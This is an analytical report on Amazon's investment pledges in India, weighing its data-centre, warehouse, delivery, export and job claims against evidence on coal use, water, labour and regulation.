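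The most serious criticism concerns coal. Two old coal plants that supply Mumbai, one owned by Tata and the other by Adani, were due to close in 2024. The government reversed that decision in late 2023 and has extended the life of Tata's plant by at least five years. Tata had argued that the city's electricity demand was rising too fast to close the plant, and Sushmita found that data centres were the biggest source of new demand it cited. Adani attributed "most" of the expected growth to them. Tata's plant is in Mahul, a crowded district, and produces nearly a third of the fine-particle pollution there, according to Manoj Kumar of the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air.

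Amazon spokeswoman Kylee Yonas replied that the company had not caused Mumbai's "emission challenges". She pointed to 53 solar and wind projects in India that Amazon supports, which she said could generate over 4 million megawatt-hours a year once they are all running.

Sushmita's evidence is good for data centres as a group but weaker for Amazon. Tata and Adani were arguing to keep their own plants open, so they had a motive to stress future demand, and neither was describing Amazon alone. The reversal also came more than two years before the $48 billion pledge. But Amazon was already a large user of electricity in 2023, and its planned growth will make the plants harder to close unless Mumbai gets other reliable power.

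Amazon's renewable projects are a partial answer. Their expected output is more than six times what its Mumbai data centres used in 2023. But data centres run day and night, and a wind farm in another state does not necessarily deliver power to Mumbai on a still evening. AWS has bought 1.1 gigawatts of clean energy in India so far. Its recent projects include these wind farms:

- 180 megawatts at Dharapuram in Tamil Nadu
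- 100 megawatts at Koppal in Karnataka
- 99 megawatts at Solapur in Maharashtra

Only the Solapur wind farm is in the same state as Mumbai. If it runs at an average of 30% of its capacity, a reasonable assumption for Indian wind, it will produce about 260,000 megawatt-hours a year, about 40% of what Amazon's Mumbai data centres used in 2023.

Residents of Thane worry that the Balkum site will overload the local power supply. Amazon's spokesperson told The Wire that the site would have its own high-voltage substation and would not draw on the distribution grid that serves homes and businesses. Amazon says it does this "wherever possible in India". A separate substation should protect the neighbourhood's cables and transformers, but it does not reduce the electricity that power stations have to generate, so it does not address the criticism about coal.

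Telangana, by contrast, keeps data centres as customers of the state's distribution companies and offers them power from two separate sources in case one fails, according to The India Forum's *The Looming Energy and Water Burden of India’s Data Centres*.

Backup diesel generators are another source of pollution. Sushmita reported that the colocation data centres Amazon uses in Mumbai had bought 41 by late 2025 and were seeking approval for more. At Balkum, residents count 193. AWS says its generators have emission controls that go beyond legal requirements. Backup generators normally run only during tests and power cuts, so the pollution depends heavily on how reliable the grid is. If each generator at Balkum produces two to three megawatts, which is common at large data centres, their combined capacity is roughly 390 to 580 megawatts, including spares, which gives some idea of the site's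 size.

### Water, heat and noise

Amazon and a residents' group disagree about how much water the data centre in Thane will need. Amazon says the centre will use no water for cooling, and that its permit is for 10,000 litres a day for drinking and toilets. The group, Wake Up Thanekar, points out that Amazon told the state government in August 2025 that it needed 125,000 litres a day, and says the municipal corporation has agreed to supply 12 million litres a day of recycled sewage water. PSU Watch's *NCP (SP) opposes data centre project in Thane* reports that an opposition politician compared the 12 million litres with the city's daily shortage of 30 million litres.

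The comparison with the shortage is misleading if the 12 million litres are treated sewage, because nobody would drink that water. The amount also looks implausibly high as a forecast of use. AWS withdrew 384 million litres for its whole Mumbai operation in 2025, or just over a million a day, and 12 million is more than 11 times that daily average. The corporation may have reserved supply for later phases or a different cooling design. Still, residents have good reason to ask why it would offer so much water to a site that supposedly needs almost none.

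Amazon says it does not currently use water for cooling in any Indian data centre, but this is hard to reconcile with some of AWS's own publications. AWS's fact sheet on India describes evaporative cooling, which uses water, although that passage may refer to its practice worldwide. The fact sheet leaves the figures for water used per unit of electricity blank for both regions. If none of the million litres a day in Mumbai is used for cooling, staff use alone is not enough to explain it. At 45 litres per person, a typical allowance for an office, that much water would supply about 23,000 workers, far more than 16 data centres need. Construction may account for some of it, as may rented buildings whose owners cool them with water. Hyderabad's total was much smaller, at 56 million litres for the year.

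AWS aims to be "water positive" worldwide by 2030, meaning it would return more water to communities than it uses in its direct operations. It was 75% of the way there at the end of 2025. Amazon had a separate 2027 goal for all its Indian facilities and announced in 2026 that it had met it a year early, according to Republic World's *Amazon Points to Water Conservation Steps in India Amid Data Centre Scrutiny*.

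In an October 2025 report on a leaked memo, SourceMaterial wrote that Amazon's water target included only half of its data centres' water consumption. Amazon's published target covers only direct operations, which would exclude, for example, the water that power stations use to generate the company's electricity.

Where the water is returned also matters. AWS's largest project in Maharashtra replenishes about 1.3 billion litres a year, more than three times what the company withdraws in Mumbai. The project raises groundwater for some 700 farming families but does little for a water shortage in Thane.

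Telangana plans to supply data centres with treated waste water instead of fresh water. W.Media reported in July 2026 that the state was starting work on two pipelines, one to Bharat Future City, where AWS is building. If Amazon keeps to its policy of cooling without water, its new data centre will need little of this supply.

Cooling without water generally takes more electricity on hot days. It also makes the residents' concern about heat more relevant, because nearly all the electricity a data centre uses ends up as heat, and the air-cooled chillers that Amazon plans for Balkum will release it into the surrounding air. Amazon rejects the claim that this would warm the neighbourhood and says it has designed the facility to manage heat. The effect depends on the site's power, the height of the outlets and the wind, and the Kakodkar committee is better placed than either side to assess it.

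Residents also fear a constant hum from the cooling equipment. AWS says it reduces low-frequency noise with sound-dampening materials, enclosures and mufflers. These measures can work well, but the nearest homes are only 40 metres away, and noise measurements taken there would be better evidence than AWS's description of its equipment.

Some residents also fear that Amazon could get water and electricity ahead of households in a shortage. Their campaign began after they learned that data centres count as essential services, according to a Hindustan Times article reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Amazon's promises about its substation and its cooling would reduce that risk if it keeps them, but only the government can change the classification.

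## The remaining $27 billion: shopping, delivery and other businesses

About $27 billion of the pledge, more than half, is for businesses other than AI and cloud. Amazon has not said how it will divide that money among shopping, delivery, video and the rest. It has named several warehousing and delivery projects, but their known costs add up to only a small part of the total.

### The warehouses and delivery stations of 2026

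By mid-September Amazon had nearly met its 2026 target of more than 20 new fulfilment centres and had exceeded its target of more than 100 delivery stations. Business Standard's *Amazon expands operations network across India ahead of festive season* (2026) lists 20 new fulfilment centres, 150 delivery stations and six sort centres, where workers group parcels by destination. Abhinav Singh, who runs Amazon's operations in India, described the sites as operational.

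The company has stressed smaller cities and towns outside India's big metropolitan areas. Raipur, Ranchi and Varanasi are getting their first Amazon fulfilment centres, according to ITLN's *Amazon India adds 20 fulfilment centres, 150 delivery stations* (2026). All six sort centres are outside the metropolitan areas, but only seven of the 20 fulfilment centres are. The delivery stations are the most widely spread, across 118 cities and towns. Twelve of these places had no Amazon station before, and eight of the twelve are in India's remote north-east, including Ukhrul in Manipur and Wokha in Nagaland.

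The expansion raises Amazon's storage capacity in India by half, to 64 million cubic feet. The increase of about 21 million cubic feet averages roughly a million for each of the 20 new fulfilment centres. An existing large centre at Panchla, near Kolkata, holds 1.1 million cubic feet, according to Outlook Business' *Amazon's Operational Capex Focus Drives Faster Deliveries*. The new centres are therefore probably full-sized warehouses, although extensions to older buildings may account for some of the growth.

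### Amazon Now

On 24 June, the day before the pledge, Amazon announced a plan to expand its quick-commerce service to 300 cities but set no date for reaching that number. India Seatrade News (2026) reported that the service then had more than 500 small warehouses in just over 15 cities, and that the target set in April had been 1,000 warehouses in 100 cities.

By 1 October Amazon Now had reached more than 120 cities, twice as many as two weeks earlier, and had nearly 800 warehouses (Business Standard, *Amazon expands ultra-fast delivery service Amazon Now to over 120 cities*, 2026). It had passed April's target for cities but was still about 200 short of the target for warehouses.

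The number of cities overstates how much Amazon has built, because coverage in the new ones must be thin. In June the service averaged more than 30 warehouses per city. Since then it has added about 300 warehouses and 105 cities, which is fewer than three warehouses for each new city even if all of them went there. Some almost certainly went to the older cities, since on 17 June Amazon (2026) announced more than 100 "urban fulfilment centres", a larger type of quick-commerce warehouse with four times the selection, for cities such as Bengaluru, Chennai, Delhi, Hyderabad and Mumbai.

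The basic warehouses are small, comparable to an American drugstore, and stock about 3,500 products, according to Fortune's *Amazon's promise of 30-minute delivery collides with memories of Domino's drivers crashing* (2026), an Associated Press report on the service worldwide.

### The $300 million and the Sammaan programme

Amazon has separately announced several parts of the $300 million that it promised in April for delivery and workers' welfare. The $300 million covers the 20 fulfilment centres, the 150 delivery stations, the urban fulfilment centres and better insurance for delivery workers, so adding these announcements to it would count the same money twice.

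Sammaan, a welfare programme for delivery workers, also draws on the $300 million. ITLN's *Amazon to expand Now to 300 cities, launches Sammaan Programme* lists scholarships for workers' children, insurance, road safety measures and help with claiming government benefits. Much of this predates Sammaan. Amazon awarded 5,000 scholarships in 2025, for example, and announced the insurance in May. Helping drivers enrol in a public health scheme is useful but adds little to Amazon's investment, because the government pays for the treatment.

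The insurance covers nearly 90,000 delivery workers for up to 150,000 rupees (about $1,600) in hospital costs and up to a million rupees (about $10,800) for accidents, according to Amazon (2026).

Amazon also plans to have 250 rest centres by the end of 2026, up from 100. These have air-conditioned seating, toilets, drinking water and phone charging, and couriers from any company can use them for free. The first 100 are in cities including Delhi, Bengaluru, Chennai and Mumbai, and serve more than 150,000 workers a month. Amazon expected to open 50 more by the end of May. In its June announcements, Amazon repeated the target but did not say how many centres were open.

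### How much of the $27 billion the named projects explain

Amazon has not published the cost of a typical Indian fulfilment centre or delivery station. The best guide is its spending in 2025, when it invested 2,000 crore rupees, or about $233 million, in its Indian operations. Amazon (2026) says this money paid for 17 fulfilment centres, six sort centres and 75 delivery stations. If all of it had gone on the fulfilment centres, they would have cost an average of less than $14 million each. The actual average was lower, because the money also covered the other sites, welfare programmes and new technology.

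These figures are probably low because of who owns and runs the buildings. Logistics companies operate the new sites for Amazon. If landlords own many of them, Amazon pays for the equipment at the start and for rent and services later. The yearly budgets may leave out most of those later payments.

Repeating the 2026 budget every year from 2026 through 2030 would cost $1.5 billion, less than 6% of the $27 billion. The budget grew by 40% in rupees between 2025 and 2026. If it kept growing at that rate, the five-year total would be about $3.3 billion.

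A third estimate uses deliberately high costs. If Amazon paid $50 million for each fulfilment centre and $2 million for each delivery station, and opened as many each year as in 2026, the total would be $6.5 billion. Ten Amazon Now warehouses in each of 300 cities, at an assumed $1 million each, would add $3 billion.

| Assumption | Total for 2026–2030 | Share of $27 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $300 million every year | $1.5 billion | 6% |
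| Budget grows 40% a year | $3.3 billion | 12% |
| High building costs, 2026 pace | $6.5 billion | 24% |
| The same, plus 3,000 Amazon Now warehouses | $9.5 billion | 35% |

The first two estimates are more credible, since they start from Amazon's own budgets. Even the highest leaves about $17.5 billion unexplained.

Wages could account for much of the gap, because Amazon has counted employees' pay as investment before. If it employed 100,000 people in India at an average cost of $15,000 a year, to take round numbers, their pay would total $7.5 billion over five years. That is more than the high-cost estimate for all the warehouses and delivery stations. However, some of Amazon's employees in India work for AWS, and Amazon may count their pay as cloud investment instead.

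The rest could include rent, software, the payments business Amazon Pay, and films and series for Prime Video. It could also include money from the parent company to cover losses in India, if Amazon counts that as investment. Without a breakdown, outsiders cannot tell how much of the $27 billion will pay for new buildings or equipment in India.

### Why Amazon is expanding delivery

On the day of the pledge, Phartiyal (2026) wrote for Bloomberg in *Amazon pledges additional US$13 bil in India AI outlays* that Amazon's shopping business had lagged behind Flipkart, which the American retailer Walmart controls. Amazon also trailed local companies such as Blinkit in quick commerce.

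Blinkit leads that market, followed by Zepto and Swiggy, according to Pandey's *Amazon Now Crosses $1 Billion Annualised Revenue In India*. Flipkart started its service in 2024, a year before Amazon, and was in more than 150 cities by September 2026. Reliance, India's largest retailer, competes differently because it can fill online orders from its thousands of shops. Amazon has no such chain in India, so it has to build warehouses to get equally close to customers.

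Amazon Now's sales reached an annual rate of $1 billion in September, based on the previous three months. This figure is the value of the goods sold. Independent sellers receive most of it and Amazon earns fees, so Amazon's revenue from the service is much smaller.

Samir Kumar, who heads Amazon's Indian business, said Prime subscribers shop three times as often once they start using Amazon Now. If that holds, fast delivery could be worth a loss on individual orders. But the figure probably overstates the service's effect, because people who were about to shop more anyway, perhaps after moving house or having a child, may also be the most likely to try it.

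Blinkit has made an operating profit for several quarters, which suggests that rapid delivery can be profitable in dense Indian cities. But Swiggy is limiting its spending, and Zepto postponed its stock market listing after failing to get the valuation it wanted.

Amazon is expanding into smaller cities because most of its customers are there. Second- and third-tier cities provide over 65% of its Indian orders and 85% of its new customers, Amazon says. Everyday goods such as soap and rice make up nearly half of the items it ships. They earn little per parcel, and delivering them from a distant warehouse can easily cost more than the sale brings in, whereas a fulfilment centre in Ranchi or Varanasi shortens the journey.

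### The ban on selling its own stock

Indian law limits what Amazon can do with its warehouses. In many countries, Amazon buys goods wholesale and sells them itself, alongside independent sellers. In India, a foreign-owned shopping site may run only a marketplace for other sellers. If a customer in Pune orders a kettle on Amazon.in, the kettle must belong to another seller, though Amazon may store and deliver it and charge the seller for both services.

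Kapadia and Mukherjee explain in *DPIIT relaxes FDI norms for export-oriented inventory-based e-commerce* that the government drew this distinction in 2016. In 2018 it added a test to stop marketplaces from controlling stock through a friendly seller. If a seller makes more than 25% of its purchases from the marketplace company or its group, the law treats the marketplace as controlling the seller's stock. A seller that buys 100 million rupees' worth of goods a year could therefore buy no more than 25 million of that from an Amazon wholesale company.

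Amazon can still build any number of warehouses, but it depends on sellers to stock them. This is a problem for quick commerce, which requires keeping thousands of products in stock at hundreds of separate places. Blinkit can hold its own stock because its parent, Eternal, capped foreign shareholding at 49.5% in 2025 and so qualified as Indian-owned. Reliance can also hold its own stock.

The government relaxed the ban in 2026, but only for exports. A policy note of 23 July, reproduced by TaxGuru (2026), lets a foreign-owned site buy and hold Indian-made goods if it sells them abroad. Amazon could now buy shirts from a factory in Tamil Nadu, hold them as its own stock and sell them to shoppers in the United States.

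India Briefing dates the change to 5 August, when the trade authorities issued rules on registration and procedure. But the policy note made the investment rule depend on a further notification under India's foreign exchange law. The finance ministry issued that notification on 2 September, according to TaxGuru's *Foreign Exchange Management (Non-debt Instruments) (Fourth Amendment) Rules, 2026* (2026).

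Exporters may not sell export stock in India. If an American customer returns a shirt, for example, the exporter may not resell it in India, even through another company (Basis Point Insight, *DGFT Notifies Rules for Inventory-Based E-commerce Exports*). India Briefing advises companies to keep separate warehousing and accounts for their export and domestic businesses. Amazon may therefore need new buildings for exports, or at least separate areas in existing ones. It could spend some of the $27 billion on this, but doing so was not a condition of the pledge, which Amazon made four weeks before the policy note.

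### Objections from small traders

In July 2026, the All India Consumer Products Distributors Federation, which represents wholesalers that supply neighbourhood shops, claimed that Amazon Now already breaks the ownership rules. It made the same accusation against Flipkart and asked the commerce ministry for a review (Rishabh Raj, Business Standard Hindi edition, 2026).

Amazon says the goods on Amazon Now are "offered by our sellers", which is what the law requires. It also says it uses AI to plan inventory and forecast demand. A company that works out which products belong in each small warehouse has considerable practical influence over the stock, even if it owns none of it. The distributors may therefore be right that the service resembles a shop run by Amazon, but they could still lose the legal argument because the 2018 test depends on where sellers buy their goods. The sellers' purchase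 records would be the best evidence, and the ministry is better placed than the distributors to obtain them.

The Confederation of All India Traders, which represents small shopkeepers, wants tougher action against predatory pricing (selling below cost to drive out competitors) and against sites that manipulate search results or favour certain sellers, according to Ramakrishnan in *CAIT Welcomes New E-Commerce Rules, Seeks Tougher Action Against Predatory Pricing*. The confederation welcomed new consumer rules that will require clearer labelling of sponsored listings and discounts from January 2027, but clearer labels do not stop a wealthy company from selling at a loss.

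In 2024, investigators at India's competition regulator concluded that Amazon and Flipkart had given preference to selected sellers, which lends some support to the traders' complaint. Both companies deny wrongdoing. Amazon also argues that its marketplace helps traders, and says it has brought 12 million small businesses online. But a neighbourhood shop that loses customers to Amazon Now doesn't benefit from the marketplace unless it sells there too, and its wholesaler may lose sales either way.

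### Delivery workers and speed

Unions object mainly to low pay and the pressure of very fast delivery. The Indian Federation of App-Based Transport Workers helped call a national strike on 31 December 2025, involving couriers for Amazon and several rivals. Its demands included better pay and an end to ten-minute delivery.

Amazon's answer on safety rests partly on the short distance between its warehouses and customers. A courier riding at 20 km/h covers two kilometres in six minutes, so has no need to speed. A five-kilometre ride takes 15 minutes at that speed, and a promise of delivery within minutes puts more pressure on the courier. The risk may be greater in Amazon Now's newer cities, where it has few warehouses, although lighter traffic could offset some of it.

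The company also says its software warns drivers about unsafe riding, prompts them to take breaks and accounts for difficult routes when it assigns work. It provides free ambulances in more than 730 cities. Accident rates per million deliveries would help show whether these measures work.

Amazon's welfare programmes do less to address pay. Insurance and rest centres help couriers, particularly in extreme heat, but none of the measures Amazon has listed under Sammaan raises what a courier earns per delivery. Many couriers work for Amazon's delivery contractors, which makes it harder for a union to negotiate with Amazon, which sets the delivery times.

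## The December 2025 pledge of $35 billion

On 10 December 2025 Amit Agarwal, Amazon's senior vice-president for emerging markets, announced that the company would invest more than $35 billion in India by 2030. He was speaking at the Smbhav Summit, Amazon's annual event for small businesses in New Delhi. Amazon had thus pledged 73% of the $48 billion six months before Jassy met Modi in the same city.

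Lokmat Times' *Amazon to invest USD 35 billion in India by 2030* (2025) noted that Microsoft had pledged $17.5 billion the day before. Amazon probably did not choose its date in response, since it had also held the previous year's summit on 10 December.

Amazon wrote that the money would go on expanding its businesses and on "three strategic pillars": AI-driven digitisation, export growth and job creation. These pillars are goals, with little detail about what Amazon will buy. In January 2026 Amazon listed more concrete items, including fulfilment centres, transport networks, data centres, digital payments and its "growing talent pool". The last item suggests that wages count towards the $35 billion, as they did towards Amazon's earlier investment.

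Amazon gave no amount for any of these purposes, and the figure of about $8 billion for AI and cloud is known only by subtraction. Amazon also gave no starting year in December. In June, Jassy said the $35 billion was for "between 2026 and 2030", according to Open Magazine's *PM Modi Welcomes Amazon's $48 Billion India Investment*.

### Four targets that did not change

Amazon attached four targets for 2030 to the December pledge. It repeated all four in June 2026 with the same numbers.

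| Target for 2030 | December 2025 | June 2026 | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs supported | 3.8 million | 3.8 million | 10 December 2025 |
| Total exports enabled since the start | $80 billion | $80 billion | 10 December 2024 |
| Small businesses given "benefits of AI" | 15 million | 15 million | 4 December 2025 |
| Government-school students taught about AI | 4 million | 4 million | 4 December 2025 |

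Amazon therefore increased its planned investment by $13 billion, or 37%, without raising its jobs target. It wrote "over 3.8 million jobs" in one place in its June announcement but gave the figure as 3.8 million elsewhere.

More cloud money might not mean many more jobs in 2030, because data centres need few staff once they are running and most of the construction workers will have left by then. On the capacity estimate above, servers make up about four-fifths of the cost of an AI data centre, and much of that money will probably go to suppliers abroad. It is harder to explain why $13 billion for AI infrastructure would not bring AI to any additional small businesses.

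The dates suggest a simpler explanation: Amazon never tied the targets closely to the money. Only the jobs target was new on the day of the $35 billion pledge. Amazon had set the export target a year earlier and the targets for small businesses and students six days earlier. It must already have had the larger plan when it set those later targets, so they may well belong to the same package.

### Small businesses and students

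Amazon has not defined what it means for a small business to receive the benefits of AI. The target of 15 million businesses is almost nine times the number of sellers on Amazon.in, so most would have to come from elsewhere. Amazon said it would reach them "through its different businesses", which presumably include AWS and Amazon Pay.

Sellers already have AI tools that write product listings from a photograph or short description and make video advertisements, as well as a chatbot called Seller Assistant that answers questions about running a shop on the site. In December 2025 Amazon put the number of sellers using its listing tools at "hundreds of thousands" worldwide. Reaching 15 million businesses in India alone is a very ambitious target if a business has to use such a tool regularly to count, but Amazon could do it without much effort if a business only has to have access to one or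 buy from a company that uses AI.

The student target works out at 800,000 children a year. It covers lessons, hands-on experiments, career tours and teacher training, but Amazon has set no minimum number of hours, so a child who went on a single career tour might count the same as one who took a year-long course. Amazon's description has also become grander, from "AI literacy and career awareness" on 4 December 2025 to "AI education" by June 2026.

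In December 2025 Amazon said that AWS had trained 6.2 million people in India in cloud skills since 2017. In June 2026 it said that Amazon had trained over 10 million. It seems more likely that the company began counting more kinds of training than that it trained another 3.8 million people in under seven months, after taking eight years to train the first 6.2 million.

### The $80 billion of exports

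The export target is the easiest of the four to check because it measures sales. More than 200,000 Indian businesses have joined Global Selling, Amazon's programme for selling to customers abroad, and they sold over $20 billion of goods through it in ten years. The $80 billion target includes that $20 billion, so meeting it would require $60 billion in new exports.

That is an average of $12 billion a year from 2026 to 2030. In December 2024, Amazon (2024) put cumulative exports at nearly $13 billion, which implies that sellers exported about $7 billion in the following year. If that is right, exports would have to grow by just under 19% a year to reach the target, which is demanding but plausible for online trade.

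Amazon may also be able to reach its $80 billion target more easily by counting its own purchases. When it set the target, it said the total would include Indian-made products that it sources for its own sites abroad, as well as sales by Indian businesses. Its description of the first $20 billion mentions only Global Selling. Adding its own purchases from now on would bring Amazon closer to the target without helping small exporters, although the factories that made the goods would benefit. The government's decision in July 2026 to let foreign-owned sites hold stock for export gives Amazon another way to reach the target.

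The word "enabled" gives Amazon generous credit, because the export total includes sales that merchants might have made without it. A spice merchant in Kerala who sells to Germany through Amazon, for example, might otherwise have sold through eBay, a wholesaler or her own website. Sales are also larger than the income India earns from them, since a shirt sewn in Tamil Nadu may contain imported cloth.

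### How Keystone arrives at 2.8 million jobs

Amazon aims to support one million more jobs in India than the 2.8 million it says it supported in 2024. That is growth of about 5% a year, which looks modest beside the planned rise in spending. Keystone Strategy estimated the 2.8 million, which combines four kinds of job, using an economic model rather than a count of people.

| Kind of job | Example | Published figure for India |
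|---|---|---|
| Direct | A programmer or packer whom Amazon employs | Over 120,000 (September 2024) |
| Indirect | A bricklayer whose firm builds a warehouse for Amazon | Nearly 1.4 million, including direct jobs (December 2024) |
| Induced | A barber whose customers include the programmer and the bricklayer | None |
| Seasonal | A packer whom Amazon needs for the weeks around Diwali | More than 110,000 (2024) |

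Amazon's own employees make up only about 4% of the jobs it claims to support in India. In the United States, they made up about a fifth of the 4.8 million jobs it claimed. The American total included 1.8 million jobs at independent sellers, and Amazon has not made clear whether the Indian total also includes sellers' staff.

If the published counts are comparable, subtracting the direct, indirect and seasonal jobs from 2.8 million leaves about 1.3 million induced jobs, nearly half of the total. The comparison is unreliable because the 1.4 million is a running total since Amazon came to India, while the 2.8 million is for a single year.

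Keystone explains its general method in *Amazon's Economic Impact*, which names Amazon as the client. It starts with what Amazon spends in each industry, then uses national input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. From these it calculates multipliers, which convert spending into total output and jobs.

Suppose Amazon pays an Indian builder 100 crore rupees for a warehouse, and every Indian business spends half of what it receives on supplies from other Indian businesses. The builder spends 50 crore on cement and steel, those suppliers spend 25 crore, and so on. Including Amazon's payment, the total comes to 200 crore. If the economy has one job for every two million rupees of output, the warehouse supports 1,000 jobs for a year.

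The estimate depends heavily on how much of the money stays in the country. If each business spent only 30% of its receipts on Indian supplies, the total would be 143 crore and the warehouse would support about 710 jobs. A real model does the same calculation for dozens of industries at once. In standard notation, x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where d lists Amazon's spending by industry, A holds the purchases each industry makes per rupee of output, I is the identity matrix and x is each industry's resulting output. To include induced jobs, the modeller treats households as another industry, which sells labour and buys groceries and haircuts.

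### What the model can and cannot show

A model of this kind gives a reasonable idea of how much economic activity is connected to a company's spending, and it can show which industries receive the money. Keystone's method follows RIMS II, a system from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The bureau warns that RIMS II gives "approximate order-of-magnitude estimates" and works best for small changes in a regional economy, a description that doesn't fit a year of Amazon's operations across all of India.

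The planned increase from 2.8 to 3.8 million jobs is about 36%. An order-of-magnitude estimate can easily be wrong by more than that, so nobody will be able to tell from such a model whether Amazon added a million jobs. Because the model also calculates jobs from spending, the estimate will almost automatically go up if Amazon invests more, whatever happens to employment in India.

The model's most important gap is that it does not account for what would have happened without Amazon. It counts the courier who delivers soap for Amazon Now but does not subtract the assistant a neighbourhood shop lets go because its customers now order soap online. It also credits Amazon with the bricklayer's job even if he would otherwise have been building flats for somebody else. *Input-Output Models for Impact Analysis*, a paper on BEA's website, traces the employment multiplier to the economist Richard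 Kahn, who worked it out in 1931 for government spending during high unemployment. Even then, Kahn allowed for limits on supply and for rising prices. The assumption that new spending draws in idle workers is probably more reasonable for labourers in Ranchi than for software engineers in Bengaluru, whom other companies would hire.

Outsiders cannot easily check Keystone's Indian estimate. Keystone refers readers to an Amazon article for the Indian results, and Amazon's announcements do not break down the 2.8 million. The American research institute RTI was more open about its sources in a separate study of AWS's customers in India, naming the Asian Development Bank's tables of trade between Indian industries, a labour force survey and income data from the Reserve Bank of India. Amazon calls Keystone "independent", which is true of its ownership but a little misleading because Amazon hires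 the firm every year to update the analysis. This relationship does not make the estimate wrong, but it makes the missing details more important.

Amazon has already benefited from a change of definition. In 2020 it promised to create two million direct and indirect jobs in India by 2025. It counted 1.16 million in 2022 and nearly 1.4 million in December 2024. After the Keystone study came out, Amazon said it had exceeded the goal, citing 2.8 million "direct, indirect and induced jobs". The 2020 promise had not mentioned induced jobs. By the original definition, Amazon needed about 600,000 more jobs in 2025 alone, more than twice as many as it had added between the 2022 and 2024 counts, so it very probably missed the goal.

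### Amazon's job cuts

Amazon made the jobs pledge between the two largest rounds of a long series of cuts to its office staff.

| Date | Jobs cut worldwide | Jobs cut in India |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | About 14,000 | 800 to 1,000, according to press reports |
| January 2026 | About 16,000 | 500 to 700, according to press reports |
| Early October 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Some, number unknown |
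| Late October 2026 | About 250 | Unknown |
| 1 December 2026 | Fewer than 1,000 | Unknown |

Outlook Business' *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Job Cuts Globally* gives the Indian figure for October 2025. Storyboard18 reported the January figure, citing Business Standard, which relied on unnamed sources. Amazon confirmed neither figure. The January cuts in India affected both AWS and the shopping business, and the sources partly blamed disappointing results from recent sales events. Amazon executive Beth Galetti wrote to staff that month that announcing broad cuts every few months was "not our plan" (Amazon, 2026).

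The later rounds have been much smaller. The early October round mainly affected the division that runs Amazon's shopping sites and included employees in India, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Amazon Makes Fresh Job Cuts, Mainly in Retail Division* (2026). Nair's *We've made a difficult decision* (2026) reported that the December round affected Kindle, books, human resources and Amazon Business. At least one other round of fewer than 1,000 job cuts took place earlier in 2026. Free Press Journal's *How Many Employees Has Amazon Laid Off This Year?* (2026) gave a minimum of about 17,250 layoffs for the year by the end of October.

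The two large rounds of cuts come to between 1,300 and 1,700 jobs in India, a little over 1% of Amazon's employees there. This is tiny compared with a target of a million more jobs, and it does not show that Amazon will miss the target. But the cuts fit poorly with the impression the target is likely to give, that a million more people will work for Amazon. The company could meet the target without hiring anyone itself, as long as its spending supported enough work at builders, delivery contractors and the shops where their employees spend their wages.

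Amazon's direct employment in India may not be growing. Amazon reported over 120,000 direct jobs in September 2024, and Outlook Business reported about 120,000 in October 2025, although the magazine may have repeated the older number. The jobs Amazon cut were office jobs, which usually pay far more than packing or delivery, so replacing them with an equal number of packing or delivery jobs would usually lower total wages without changing the job count.

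## Pledges from 2014 to 2023 and the money spent since

Amazon made four large investment pledges to India before December 2025. It appears to have invested at least as much as it promised in 2014, 2016 and 2020. The 2023 pledge is harder to judge, because Amazon has almost certainly widened what it counts as investment since then.

### The pledges in order

Amazon promised India $2 billion on 30 July 2014, a year after Amazon.in opened. Flipkart had announced $1 billion of new funding the day before, and Amazon's sum was larger than all the money Flipkart had raised since its launch (Business Standard's *Amazon goes one up on Flipkart, to invest $2 bn*). Until then Amazon had allocated about $300 million to India, according to domain-b's *Amazon to outdo Flipkart with fresh $2-bn investment in India* (2014). Amazon did not say when it would start spending the new money (AKIpress' *Indian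 online retailer Flipkart raises $1 billion*). That September its founder, Jeff Bezos, stood on a lorry in Bengaluru and presented a $2 billion cheque to Amit Agarwal, the executive who announced the $35 billion pledge eleven years later.

In June 2016 Bezos promised another $3 billion at a business gala in Washington that Modi attended. NDTV (2016) reported that this brought the total to more than $5 billion. In *Amazon Makes Good On Its Indian Promise*, Meyer (2016) wrote that Amazon was "cagey" about how and when it would spend the money.

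In January 2020, Amazon made a smaller, more specific pledge to spend $1 billion over five years bringing 10 million small businesses online (Amazon, 2020). It planned to open "digital haats", named after India's local markets, in 100 cities and villages, where traders could get help with product photographs, warehousing and marketing. Amazon had already committed $5.5 billion to India, according to The Tribune's *Amazon commits $1 bn for small businesses in India*, so the new total was $6.5 billion. The 2014 and 2016 pledges account for $5 billion of the earlier sum, and the other $500 million may have been for a food retail business that the Indian government approved in 2017.

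Amazon says it brought 12 million small businesses online, beating the 2020 target. In its account of the results, it does not say whether it spent the $1 billion.

In June 2023 Jassy promised to invest another $15 billion across all of Amazon's businesses in India. According to the Indian magazine Swarajya and NDTV's *Amazon Plans To Invest $15 Billion More In India* (2023), he said the company had invested $11 billion so far, so the total would reach $26 billion by 2030.

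| Date | New money | Total including earlier money | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014 | $2 billion | About $2.3 billion | None announced | Online shopping |
| June 2016 | $3 billion | Over $5 billion | None announced | Indian operations |
| January 2020 | $1 billion | About $6.5 billion | Five years | Bringing small businesses online |
| June 2023 | $15 billion | $26 billion | To 2030 | All businesses |

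The $11 billion is the best evidence that Amazon kept its earlier promises. If it includes the $3.7 billion that AWS invested from 2016 to 2022, about $7.3 billion went to other businesses, slightly more than the $6.5 billion pledged by 2020. However, the $11 billion is Amazon's own figure, and the 2014 and 2016 pledges had no deadlines.

### Why reports in 2023 disagreed about the new money

Some early reports of the June 2023 pledge put the new money at $6.5 billion instead of $15 billion. The Jakarta Post's *Amazon raises investment in India to $26 billion by 2030* (2023), a Reuters story, mentioned earlier plans of $12.9 billion for AWS, announced a month before, and $6.5 billion, mostly for shopping. Subtracting both from $26 billion leaves $6.6 billion, which is almost certainly how Reuters reached its figure. The story therefore happened to include two separate sums of $6.5 billion,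 one for the new money and one for the older shopping plan.

Reuters had apparently treated the $26 billion as the sum of everything Amazon had ever pledged. Jassy's total was the $11 billion Amazon had already invested plus $15 billion to come. Another version of the Reuters story gave the $15 billion correctly, as did Amazon (2023) on its own site. But the smaller figure had already spread, and SiliconANGLE's *Amazon commits to invest $26B in India through 2030* (2023) repeated it two days later.

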